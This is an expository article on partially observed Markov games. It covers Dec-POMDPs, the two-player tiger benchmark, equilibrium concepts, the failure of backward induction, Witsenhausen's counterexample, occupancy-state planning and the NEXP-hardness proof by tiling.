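# Partially observed Markov games and why they are intractable in general

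## Games in which no player sees the whole state

A partially observed Markov game (POMG) is a mathematical model of several players who act over a series of steps in a world that changes as they act. The world has a state, such as the positions of all the robots in a warehouse or the cards in every hand at a poker table, and no player sees all of it. Each player receives its own observations, chooses its own actions and collects its own rewards. Much of the literature calls the same model a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). The model grew out of operations research, control theory and game theory, and most older models of decision making over time are special cases of it.

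Partially observed Markov games are so general that, in the worst case, no efficient method can find the best joint behaviour from a full description of the rules, and no learner can find it by playing a reasonable number of games. These theorems are about the hardest instances. Many particular games are much easier, and trained programs play some of them very well.

### From one decision maker to several

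The simplest model in the family is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one decision maker sees the whole state. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. Play lasts a fixed number of steps, called the horizon H, and the aim is to maximize the expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the decision maker can ignore earlier states and actions and needs only a rule that gives an action for each step and state. A computer can find the best rule by working backwards from the last step.

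A standard toy problem shows the effect of hiding the state. A person stands in a corridor with two doors. Behind one is a tiger, behind the other a treasure, and the person may open either door or listen. If the doors were glass, this would be an MDP with two states and an obvious solution. Because they are solid, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The person must rely on hearing, and a growl seems to come from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15.

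The person in the corridor can use Bayes' rule to turn the history of observations and actions so far into a belief, which is a probability for each state. After one growl from the left, the tiger is 85% likely to be behind the left door. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 97%, while a growl from the right returns it to 50%. The person needs to remember only the belief, because the same action is best after any two histories that lead to the same belief with the same number of steps left.

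A Markov game, often called a stochastic game, extends a Markov decision process to several players, all of whom see the whole state. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. The players act simultaneously, and their joint action determines each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state.

A POMG has both complications. If two people stand in the corridor, cannot talk, and each hear growls that the other does not, one may hear the tiger on the left while the other hears it on the right. Each person's best action depends on where the tiger is and on what the other is about to do, which depends on growls that only the other has heard.

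### The model in full

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, give a definition that covers any number of players and any mixture of common and conflicting interests. A POMG with n players has the following parts:

- a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode of play;
- a finite set S of states, with a probability distribution μ₁ over the state at the first step;
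- for each player i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions, where one action from every player makes up a joint action a;
- for each player i, a finite set Oᵢ of observations, where one observation for every player makes up a joint observation o;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which may differ from step to step;
- emission probabilities for each joint observation in each state, which form an emission matrix with a row per joint observation and a column per state;
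- a reward function rᵢ for each player.

The joint sets are products of the individual ones, so the tables grow quickly with the number of players. Ten players with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions.

At each step, the state s generates a joint observation with the probabilities in its column of the emission matrix, and each player sees only its own component. Each player then collects its reward, and all players choose their actions simultaneously. The next state is drawn according to the transition probabilities, and the episode ends after H steps. No player ever sees the state or the other players' observations or actions.

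Definitions differ in how they treat rewards and observations. In the definition by Liu and colleagues, a player's reward is a function of its own observation, so the reward gives the player no new information. The literature on teams usually lets the reward depend on the hidden state and the joint action, and assumes that the players do not see the reward. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) explain in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that a visible reward could reveal something about the state that the observations leave out, whereas the model is supposed to put all the players' information into the observations. Team models also let the emission probabilities depend on the last joint action, but this makes no essential difference because the last joint action can always be made part of the state.

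At step h, a player's private history is the sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₕ of its observations and actions. A policy maps every possible history to an action or to a distribution over actions. Liu and colleagues represent a policy's randomness by a random seed that each player draws before the episode. Once the seed is fixed, the policy is deterministic, so a random policy is a probability distribution over deterministic ones. If the seeds are independent, the joint policy is a product policy. If all players use the same seed, the joint policy is correlated, and the players can coordinate their choices without learning what the others have observed, as drivers do at a traffic light. The value Vᵢ(π) of a joint policy π for player i is the expected sum of that player's rewards over the episode.

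### Special cases

Several restrictions of the model have names of their own.

| Model | Players | What each player sees | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | the state | one |
| POMDP | one | an observation | one |
| Markov game | several | the state | one per player |
| Dec-MDP | several | a private observation; all of them together identify the state | one, shared |
| Dec-POMDP | several | a private observation | one, shared |
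| Two-player zero-sum POMG | two | a private observation | opposite |
| POMG | several | a private observation | one per player |

In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), the players have the same goal but can still fail to achieve it because they cannot pool what they know. A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP with joint observability. For example, two robots that each know their own position exactly, and nothing about the other's, form a Dec-MDP if the state is the pair of positions. In a two-player zero-sum POMG, one player's gain is the other's loss.

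Game theorists have long studied private information with a different model, the extensive-form game. This is a tree of moves whose positions are grouped into "information sets", and a player cannot tell apart the positions within a set. Poker is the usual example. Liu and colleagues show that every such game has an efficient description as a POMG, provided the players forget nothing. Not every POMG has an efficient description as an extensive-form game, because a tree branches at each random event and its branches never rejoin. A POMG that moves among a few states for a long time can therefore unfold into a tree of exponential size.

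### Two players and a tiger

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues) adapted the tiger problem for two players to test planning algorithms. The two-player version became a standard benchmark, and *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) still uses it as its worked example.

The tiger starts behind the left or the right door with equal probability. At each step, each player listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each player independently hears a growl, from the correct side with probability 0.85. If anyone opens a door, the tiger's position resets at random and both players receive an uninformative observation, left or right with equal probability. Neither player sees the other's action, the opened door or the reward. A player who listens while the other opens a door therefore hears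 what seems to be an ordinary growl and cannot tell that the tiger may have moved.

Both players receive the same reward, which Nair and colleagues set as follows.

| What the two players do | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
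| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The rewards favor acting together, but this is difficult because each player hears only its own growl. Suppose the horizon is two, and both players listen first and then open the door away from the growl they heard. They both choose the treasure with probability 0.7225 and both choose the tiger with probability 0.0225. With the remaining probability of 0.255, their growls disagree, so they open different doors and lose 100. The expected reward of the second step is about −12.2, worse than the −2 for listening again. The best joint policy at horizon two is to listen twice, for a total of −4.

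If the players can compare growls before the second step, they can open the door they think hides the treasure when the growls agree and listen again when they do not. This raises the expected total to about 10.8. Their hearing is no better than before, so the whole gain of nearly 15 points comes from each knowing what the other heard.

With three steps, the two players can make a profit without communicating. Each player listens twice, then opens a door if both growls it heard came from the same side, and listens again otherwise. This policy is optimal and earns about 5.2 on average.

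### What counts as a solution

For a team, the goal is the joint policy with the highest expected shared reward, called the team optimum. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic. A randomised joint policy is a probability distribution over deterministic ones, so its value is a weighted average of their values and cannot exceed the largest of them.

Players with different rewards have no common optimum, so game theory uses an equilibrium instead. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which no player can raise its own value by changing only its own policy. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε that way. One can view a finite-horizon POMG as a single enormous table game in which each player picks one of its finitely many deterministic policies before play starts. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an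 equilibrium in mixed strategies, so every finite-horizon POMG has a Nash equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium can be suboptimal even when the players share a reward. In a one-step tiger problem, where the players act before hearing a growl, the expected reward is −2 if both listen, −15 if both open the same door, −46 if one opens a door and the other listens, and −100 if they open different doors. The team does best when both listen. But both opening the left door is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to listening lowers the reward from −15 to −46, and one who switches to the right door lowers it to −100. Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium, but an algorithm that improves one player's policy at a time can stop at the equilibrium worth −15.

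In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint policy at random and tells each player its own part, and no player gains by departing from its part after hearing it. In the one-step game, the mediator can toss a coin and tell both players to open the same door, left on heads and right on tails. Obeying yields −15 and disobeying yields −46 or −100, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and no product policy can reproduce it.

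A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, because each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. Suppose that the mediator uses the coin toss above with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 tells the first player to listen and the second to open the left door. Committing to follow is worth −27.4 to each player. The best fixed action is worth −40.5 to the first player and −28.4 to the second, so neither gains by opting out in advance, and the scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a first player who hears "listen" knows that the second is about to open the left door and would do better to open it too, for −15 instead of −46.

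In a game with many steps, the timing of the recommendation matters. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, each player receives a whole policy at the start and may replace it with any other. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) calls this the normal-form version and contrasts it with extensive-form notions, in which players learn each recommendation only when they reach the situation it applies to. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

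All these conditions depend on assumptions about how the other players behave. A player who cannot make such assumptions may aim for its max-min value, the highest expected reward it can guarantee whatever the others do. In a two-player zero-sum game, this value equals the player's expected reward in any Nash equilibrium.

### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy in the tiger problem is a tree. It specifies one action before the player hears anything, then one for each of the two possible growls, then one for each of the four possible pairs of growls, and so on. Over H steps the tree has 2^H − 1 nodes with three possible actions at each, so one player has 3^(2^H − 1) deterministic policies.

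The tree can leave out the player's own past actions, because the policy and the growls determine them. Oliehoek and colleagues make this point in general. At horizon three, leaving them out cuts the number of entries from 43, one for each history of actions and observations, to 7.

| Horizon | Entries in one policy | Policies of one player | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
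| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

The number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Nair and colleagues ran their exhaustive search only at horizons two and three. A machine that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would need more than two days at horizon four and about twelve trillion years at horizon five. Symmetry between the players helps little here. Karabulut and Braun treat the two players as interchangeable, which reduces the 729 joint policies at horizon two to 378, and they note that this kind of counting helps only when the players greatly outnumber the policies available to each.

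In the formula that Oliehoek and colleagues give for exhaustive search, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of states but doubly exponentially with the horizon. Exhaustive search therefore quickly becomes infeasible as the horizon grows, even in the tiger problem, which has only two states.

A problem can have a huge number of candidate policies and still be easy to solve. With glass doors, one player and ten steps, the tiger problem has 3²⁰ policies, about 3.5 billion, but a computer can solve it by making twenty separate choices, one for each state at each step. In the two-player problem, the choices can't be made separately, because each player's best action after hearing a growl depends on what the other player does after each growl it might hear. A proof that the problem is hard must rule out every fast method, including ones nobody has thought of.

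### Planning, learning and the cost of each

Solving a POMG can mean either planning or learning. In planning, the tables of transitions, emissions and rewards are known, and the task is to compute a policy. Planners for teams usually work centrally and in advance. One computer with the whole model finds the joint policy, and each player then follows its own part during play. In learning, the tables are unknown, and the learner must find a good policy by playing many episodes.

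Learning algorithms are judged by their sample complexity, which is the number of episodes they need to reach a given accuracy, and by their computing time. An algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, Liu and colleagues give algorithms that learn a large class of POMGs from a modest number of episodes but take more than polynomial time. When rewards earned during learning matter, researchers measure regret, which is the total reward the learner loses over its episodes compared with a benchmark such as the max-min value.

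Complexity theory describes the computing time needed to answer yes-or-no questions, so Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, rephrase planning as the question of whether some joint policy achieves an expected reward of at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question. They also assume that the horizon is smaller than the number of states, so that a short description can't specify an extremely long game.

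Complexity classes group such questions by the resources that an answer requires, as a function of the length n of the input:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in n.
- NP contains those that a machine could solve in polynomial time if it could guess, always correctly, at every choice.
- PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.
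- EXP contains those solvable in exponential time, at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
- NEXP contains those solvable in exponential time by a machine that can guess. Its guess may itself be exponentially long, as the full table of a policy is.

Each class contains the ones before it. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B would also give a fast method for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also in the class.

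Whether P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, is an open question, but P is known to differ from EXP and therefore from NEXP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes partial observability as raising the complexity from P for an MDP to PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, and decentralisation as raising it further, up to NEXP. If P turned out to equal PSPACE, every POMDP with a short horizon could be solved in polynomial time, but NEXP-complete problems still could not.

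## Why solving the game backwards from the end stops working

If the tiger problem has glass doors, a computer can solve it one state at a time by starting at the last step, where nothing remains to plan for, and working back to the first. This method, backward induction, works for any number of players as long as they all see the state.

### When every player sees the state

At the last step of a Markov game, each state defines a one-step game, which can be written as a table of each player's reward for every joint action. The computer solves every table and records each player's expected reward under the solution. For a team, solving a table means finding the entry with the highest shared reward. For two opponents, it means finding the max-min value, and for players with mixed interests, choosing an equilibrium.

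One step earlier, the computer again makes a table for each state. An entry now holds the immediate reward plus the average recorded value of the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

Vᵢ(s′) is the continuation value, the total reward player i can expect from the next step to the end if the next state is s′. The computer solves these tables, records their values and moves back another step, until it reaches the first step.

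In the two-player tiger problem with glass doors, the best entry at the last step is +20 in both states, earned when both players open the treasure door. One step earlier, either next state is worth 20, so all nine entries rise by 20 and the same entry stays best. A game of H steps is therefore worth 20H, and computing this takes only 2H tables of nine entries. In most games the added amount differs from entry to entry, and an action with a poor immediate reward can be the best choice because it leads to a good state.

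Solving backwards gives an equilibrium of the whole game. At the last step, the players use an equilibrium of each payoff table, so no player can gain by changing its action. The tables one step earlier already include the consequences of the last step, so no player can gain at that step either, and the argument repeats back to the start. This reasoning requires that every player knows which table it faces and that a state's value doesn't depend on how play reached it.

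### One player who cannot see the state

Backward induction also works for the single player of a POMDP if the player's belief replaces the state. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, and the expected reward of each action depends only on the current belief, so beliefs can serve as the states of an MDP.

In the one-player tiger problem with three steps, the usual rewards are −1 for listening, +10 for the treasure and −100 for the tiger. Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. At the last step, listening is worth −1, opening the left door is worth 10 − 110p, and opening the right door is worth 110p − 100, so the player should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl does not make it that sure, but two from the same side do, and opening the door on the other side is then worth about 6.7.

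One step earlier, a player who has heard one growl from the left believes p = 0.85. Opening the right door at once has an expected reward of −6.5. If the player listens, it hears the left growl again with probability 0.745 and reaches a belief worth 6.7. Otherwise p returns to 0.5, which is worth −1. Listening is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about 3.7, so the player should listen. At the first step, listening gives a reward of −1 and leads to this same situation or its mirror image, so the whole problem is worth about 2.7.

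There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the computer cannot make one table for each. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik showed in 1973 that, at any finite horizon, the optimal value is the highest of a finite number of linear functions of the belief, like the three expressions for the last step of the tiger problem. The computer can store these functions instead. Their number can grow very quickly with the horizon, so a POMDP can still be hard to solve, but backward induction remains correct.

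### What a second player changes

Suppose that two players have each listened once, and the first heard a growl from the left. The first player believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. It believes with probability only 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 that its partner also heard a growl from the left, since the two growls match if both were right or both were wrong.

If this is the last step, the value of each action to the first player depends on what the partner does after each growl it might have heard. The table gives the expected shared reward, and the first player's belief about the tiger is 85% in every row.

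| Partner's rule | First player opens right | First player listens | First player opens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always listen | −7.5 | **−2** | −84.5 |
| Open the door away from the growl | −12.2 | **−7.5** | −78.3 |
| Always open right | **+9.5** | −7.5 | −100 |
| Always open left | −100 | −84.5 | **−39.5** |

Each of the three actions is best against some rule the partner might follow. If the partner will open the left door regardless, the first player should open it too, even though it is 85% sure the tiger is there. The value of a belief about the tiger therefore depends on the partner's rule, so backward induction has no single value to record for that belief.

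If the partner's policy is known, the first player can still plan backwards by treating the partner's history as part of the hidden state and keeping a joint belief about the tiger and that history. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, show that this larger belief is a sufficient basis for the player's policy. A planner can therefore improve one player's policy at a time, holding the others fixed, until no single change helps. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, call the result person-by-person optimal and point out that it need not be the team optimum. In the table, "always open left" is the best reply to itself whichever side the growl comes from, so a planner can get stuck there, as in the one-step game.

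If the players' policies are not fixed, a player who tries to predict its partner faces a regress. The partner's action depends on what it expects the first player to do, which depends on what the first player expects of the partner, and so on. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP, which models these beliefs about beliefs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists even the version with finitely many levels of belief as PSPACE-hard, so the model does not make it easy to solve the game backwards.

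### Beliefs that depend on the policy

Another weakness of the larger belief is that it changes with the partner's policy even when the player's own history does not. Suppose the first player has listened twice and heard the tiger on the left both times. If its partner also listened twice, the tiger is on the left with probability 97%. If the partner opened a door at the first step and then listened, the first growl was noise and the tiger's position was new at the second step, so the probability is 85%. If the partner listened and then opened a door, the probability is 50%.

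The partner may also have followed a rule such as "listen, then open the right door if you heard the left side, and otherwise listen again". The probability that the tiger is on the left is then about 59% after two growls from the left, down from 85% after one. The probability falls because the partner probably heard the left side too, then opened a door and moved the tiger.

A single player in a POMDP doesn't have this problem, because only its own actions can move the tiger and it remembers them. Its belief after a given history is therefore the same whatever policy it was following. With two players, a player's belief at step three also depends on the partner's policy at steps one and two. Backward induction must solve step three before it has chosen those policies, because choosing them requires the values from step three.

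Some ways of sharing information remove this dependence, but in general the planner has to choose the early and late parts of a joint policy together.

### Actions that carry information

A player's action can also give its partner information, and a good policy may choose actions for that purpose. The classic example is from 1968, when many control engineers supposed that simple rules were enough for problems in which the state changes linearly, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. If one decision maker with perfect memory chooses every action in such a problem, some affine rule is optimal, meaning that each action is a multiple of what the decision maker has observed, plus a constant.

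Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that this fails for two players who each act once. Chance draws a number x₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first player sees x₀ exactly and can shift it by any amount u, for a penalty of k²u². The second player sees the shifted number x₁ with added normal noise of variance 1 and has to estimate x₁, for a penalty equal to the squared error. Both players want to minimize the expected total penalty.

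If the second player also saw x₀, the team would incur no penalty, because the first player could leave the number alone and the second could name it exactly. In the actual game, the first player sees x₀ exactly but is penalized for every move, while the second player has no penalty for moving but sees only a noisy version of the number.

Witsenhausen's first player shifts every positive number to +σ and every negative number to −σ. With σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the second player then only has to tell +5 from −5 through noise of size 1, and it almost never gets this wrong. The total cost is about 0.40, nearly all of it from the shifting, compared with 0.96 for the best affine rules. The first player's action is partly a message, because it gives up some accuracy in its own correction to make the number easy for the second player to read.

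The second player can interpret what it observes only if it knows the first player's rule. If it observes 3, for example, its best estimate is about 2.9 when the first player uses an affine rule that barely moves the number, but almost exactly 5 when the first player uses Witsenhausen's rule. Backward induction would settle the second player's rule first, because that player acts last, but the best rule depends on the first player's rule. The first player in turn cannot choose a rule without knowing how the second will interpret its observation.

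The optimum of this two-step problem has no known closed form. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists, and his computer experiments suggested that the cost has a very large number of stationary points, where a search by small improvements can get stuck. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves exactly when linear rules are optimal. For σ up to ½ they always are. For larger σ they are optimal only if k is at least a threshold that rises towards 2. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, nearly ten times the k in the example. Below the threshold, the first player's optimal rule is too irregular to be a "tame" function, a class that includes every function definable by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. A tame rule would settle into a steady ratio of output to input for very large inputs, and Lu and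 Li prove that the optimal rule never does.

In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) argued that the core difficulty remains when the players also have a separate channel. They were responding to the control theorist John Doyle's objection that the trouble might come only from denying the players a proper way to communicate. They also changed the noise, first to any bounded distribution and then to a disturbance that an adversary picks. In both versions, rules that move the number to one of a set of fixed points beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

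Adding steps complicates the problem further. In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) study a chain of players who each see only a noisy version of the number their predecessor left behind. A player in the middle has to use a single action both to decode the previous player's message and to encode a new one for the next player. Even when the players who pass on information are limited to linear rules, Zhu and Başar find a three-step instance with three separate local optima.

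### A coordinator who hands out rules

Planning for all the players at once is a general way to restore backward induction. In the standard version, Nayyar and colleagues imagine a coordinator that sees only what all the players know in common. The right action for each player also depends on private information, so the coordinator gives each player a prescription, which is a rule for choosing an action based on that player's private information. An example is "open the right door if you heard the left side, and otherwise listen". The coordinator need not exist, since every player can work out the prescriptions from common knowledge.

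In the smallest example by Nayyar and colleagues, two players each see a shared signal and a private one, then act once. Every signal and action has two possible values. A player's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals, so each player has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator sees the shared signal and considers its two values separately. For each value, each player has four prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator compares only 32 pairs in total and still finds the optimum.

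In the two-player tiger problem, the players share no observations, so the coordinator learns nothing during play and can choose every prescription in advance. It tracks the probability of each combination of the tiger's position and the two players' histories, a distribution that Dibangoye and colleagues call the occupancy state. After both players have listened once, this distribution has eight entries. The four with the tiger on the left are 0.361 for both players hearing it on the left, 0.064 for each of the two cases where they hear it on different sides, and 0.011 for both hearing it on the right. The four entries with the tiger on the right mirror these.

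Write ξ for the occupancy state, θ for the players' joint history and δ for the joint prescription, so that the players' joint action is a = δ(θ). The next occupancy state is

ξ′(s′, (θ, a, o)) = Σₛ ξ(s, θ) P(s′, o | s, a)

where P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ and producing the joint observation o. This update involves no chance, because the distribution already covers every way that chance could turn out. Backward induction then has its usual form:

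Vₕ(ξ) = max over δ of [R(ξ, δ) + Vₕ₊₁(ξ′)]

R(ξ, δ) is the expected immediate reward, and the maximum is over all joint prescriptions instead of actions. Dibangoye and colleagues build on a proof that the coordinator's best plan is an optimal joint policy for the original team problem, and that the value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, as for a POMDP.

The coordinator avoids the circularity because it chose the players' earlier rules itself and remembers them, just as a lone player remembers its own past actions. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) makes this explicit by defining the coordinator's history as the prescriptions it has issued and the common observations it has received. The coordinator also avoids the regress of beliefs about beliefs, because it chooses all the rules and needs only one distribution.

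That distribution has to include the players' histories. The coordinator assigns a 50% probability to the tiger being on the left whether the players have listened once or twice. But the best final step is worth −2 after one listen and about +9.2 after two, because the players' private information then matches the tiger's position more closely. A shorter summary is enough under special assumptions. In the chain of players that Zhu and Başar study, linear rules keep every distribution normal, so a single variance summarizes everything upstream, but with nonlinear rules the whole shape of the distribution matters.

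*ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) uses occupancy states for games between two opponents. It notes that an occupancy state reduces to the state itself when both players see everything, and to a belief when all actions and observations are public. But in general neither player can compute the occupancy state during play, because it depends on the other's secret policy.

### Why the exact method is still expensive

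The coordinator's problem has the same optimum as the original but is far larger. A prescription must give an action for every private history a player might have, and in the tiger problem the number of possible growl sequences doubles at each step.

| Step | Growl sequences per player | Entries in the occupancy state | Prescriptions per player | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
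| 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 4 | 8 | 128 | 6,561 | 43,046,721 |
| 5 | 16 | 512 | 43,046,721 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

The occupancy state grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the set of prescriptions grows doubly exponentially. The first three numbers in the last column multiply to 4,782,969, the number of joint policies at horizon three, because the coordinator's plans are the same joint policies, cut into steps. The planner does gain a way to compare partial plans. If two of them lead to the same occupancy state, it can drop the one that has earned less. It can also use the linear functions to bound the value of occupancy states it has not examined. Dibangoye and colleagues report good results with such a search on medium-sized test problems, but they call its scalability a serious challenge and attribute most of the computation to the maximization over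 prescriptions.

Choosing the players' rules one at a time helps somewhat. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) proposes a planner that does this and still reaches the optimum. At step four of the tiger problem, it replaces one choice among 43 million pairs of rules with two choices among 6,561 rules each. But a single player's list of rules also grows doubly exponentially.

The number of joint prescriptions grows quickly with the number of players and the amount of private information. One example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* has three players, each with four actions and eight possible pieces of private information, which gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ joint prescriptions for a single step.

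The same monograph argues that a cleverer construction could not avoid the explosion. Planning for a team is NEXP-hard, as Bernstein and colleagues proved, while planning for a single player over a short horizon needs only polynomial memory. If an efficient procedure could turn every Dec-POMDP into an equivalent POMDP of polynomial size, polynomial memory would be enough for every problem in NEXP, and PSPACE, EXP and NEXP would be the same class. Few complexity theorists believe this, though nobody has ruled it out. An efficient translation into an MDP of polynomial size is provably impossible, because MDPs can be solved in polynomial time and P is known to differ from NEXP.

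The coordinator is therefore most useful when the players have little private information. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) describes the two extremes. If the players have no common information, the problem is a general POMG with no helpful structure. If they share a reward and have no private information, each prescription is an action, and the team faces an ordinary POMDP.

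## Why optimal planning for a team is provably hard: the tiling proof

The coordinator's difficulties show only that one way of planning for a team is slow, but in 2000 Bernstein and colleagues proved that every method must be slow on some problems. For any fixed number of players, two or more, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether some joint policy in a Dec-POMDP has an expected total reward of at least a given number K. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis had already shown in the 1980s that this question is NP-hard, starting from a simpler problem with two decision makers.

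The proof has two halves, membership in NEXP and NEXP-hardness.

### Guessing a policy and checking it

The guessing machine first writes down a joint policy, which assigns one action to each history of each player. The horizon is smaller than the number of states, so no history is longer than the input, and the number of histories is at most exponential in the input's length. Writing down the policy therefore takes at most exponential time.

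The machine then computes the policy's expected total reward, which needs no guessing because the policy already fixes every action. It goes through all possible sequences of joint observations, computes the belief about the state after each one, and adds up the expected rewards from the last step back to the first. There are exponentially many sequences, so this also takes exponential time. The machine answers yes if the total is at least K. If any joint policy earns that much, some guess will produce that policy, so the question is in NEXP.

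Polynomial memory is enough to plan optimally for a lone player in a POMDP. The best action after a history depends only on that history and on what may follow, so a computer can explore the tree of histories branch by branch, keep the value of the best action and reuse the memory for the next branch. In a team, each player's history occurs in many branches, one for each history its partner may have, and the player must take the same action in all of them. A computer that explores the branches one at a time must therefore store every action it has chosen, and there are exponentially many.

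### The tiling problem

To prove the other half, it is enough to translate one NEXP-complete problem into team planning, because every problem in NEXP already translates into that one. Bernstein and colleagues chose tiling. An instance consists of a set of square tile types numbered from 0, a list of the pairs that may stand side by side, a list of the pairs that may stand one above the other, and the side n of a square board, written in binary. Each type can be used any number of times, but tiles cannot be rotated. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill the n × n board, with tile 0 in the top left corner, so that all neighbouring tiles form allowed pairs.

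Tiling is hard because a tiling can simulate a computer. *The Complexity of Tiling Problems* (Schwarzentruber, 2019) gives the construction. Each row of the board shows the machine's memory at one moment, with one tile per memory cell, and the row below shows the next moment. The vertical rules copy the cells that do not change, and the horizontal rules pass the machine's read-write head from one cell to its neighbour. The corner tile forces the first row to contain the machine's input. Where the machine has a choice of moves, more than one tile fits. A completed board therefore records a successful run, and one exists exactly when the machine has a successful run.

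The side of the board limits how long the simulated machine can run and how much memory it can use. Schwarzentruber lists the n × n problem as NP-complete if the input is as long as n, and the problem with side 2ⁿ as NEXP-complete. Writing n in binary has the same effect as using the larger side, because a board 2¹⁰⁰⁰ squares wide takes only 1,001 binary digits to specify.

Tiling is still NEXP-complete when the side length of the board is the only input. Gottesman and Irani (2009) proved this in *The Quantum and Classical Complexity of Translationally Invariant Tiling and Hamiltonian Problems* for a fixed set of tile types and rules, with a particular tile required in all four corners. The tiles build a binary counter that recovers the digits of the side length, and a simulated machine then reads those digits as its input. Complexity theorists still use tiling to prove new problems hard,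 as in *Cartesian Products in Boolean Set Theory* (2026), which starts from almost the same version that Bernstein and colleagues used.

### A game in which a policy is a tiling

The proof translates a tiling instance into a two-player game. The game randomly picks one square of the board for each player. Each player sees only its own square and names a tile for it without communicating with the other player. The game then checks whether the two answers could come from one valid tiling.

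Suppose first that n is a power of two, so that each column or row number has log₂ n binary digits. Chance draws the two squares with 4 log₂ n fair coin flips. It draws the two column numbers first, from the least significant digit up, alternating between the players, and then draws the row numbers in the same way. Each player sees the digits of its own square and a blank in place of each of the other player's digits. During this phase each player has only one available action, and the reward is 0.

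In the final step, each player names a tile type, and the game applies four checks:

1. **Same square.** If the squares coincide, the tiles must be the same.
2. **Corner.** If player 1 has the top left square, its tile must be tile 0.
3. **Right neighbour.** If player 2's square is directly to the right of player 1's, the two tiles must form an allowed horizontal pair.
4. **Lower neighbour.** If player 2's square is directly below player 1's, the two tiles must form an allowed vertical pair.

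The shared reward is 0 if the tiles pass every check that applies and −1 otherwise. The threshold K is 0, so the question is whether the team can avoid every penalty.

Each player makes only one real decision in this game. At that point its history consists of the digits of its own square, so its policy assigns one tile to each of the n² squares. Such a policy is a complete tiling of the board, valid or not, and a joint policy is a pair of tilings. Neither player can affect what the other sees, so they cannot signal to each other as in Witsenhausen's problem, and the game is hard because of private information alone.

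### Tracking two squares without storing them

The reward depends on the relative position of the two squares, but in a Markov model it can depend only on the current state and actions. The state cannot store the squares, because there are n⁴ pairs of them and the game's tables must stay polynomial in the length of the tiling instance, which grows only with log n.

Bernstein and colleagues therefore give the state six small components. One holds the last digit drawn and another counts the digits. The other four record whether the squares can still be equal, whether player 1 can still be in the corner, whether player 2 can still be the right neighbour, and whether player 2 can still be the lower neighbour. Each component is a finite automaton, a device with a limited set of internal states that changes state as each digit arrives.

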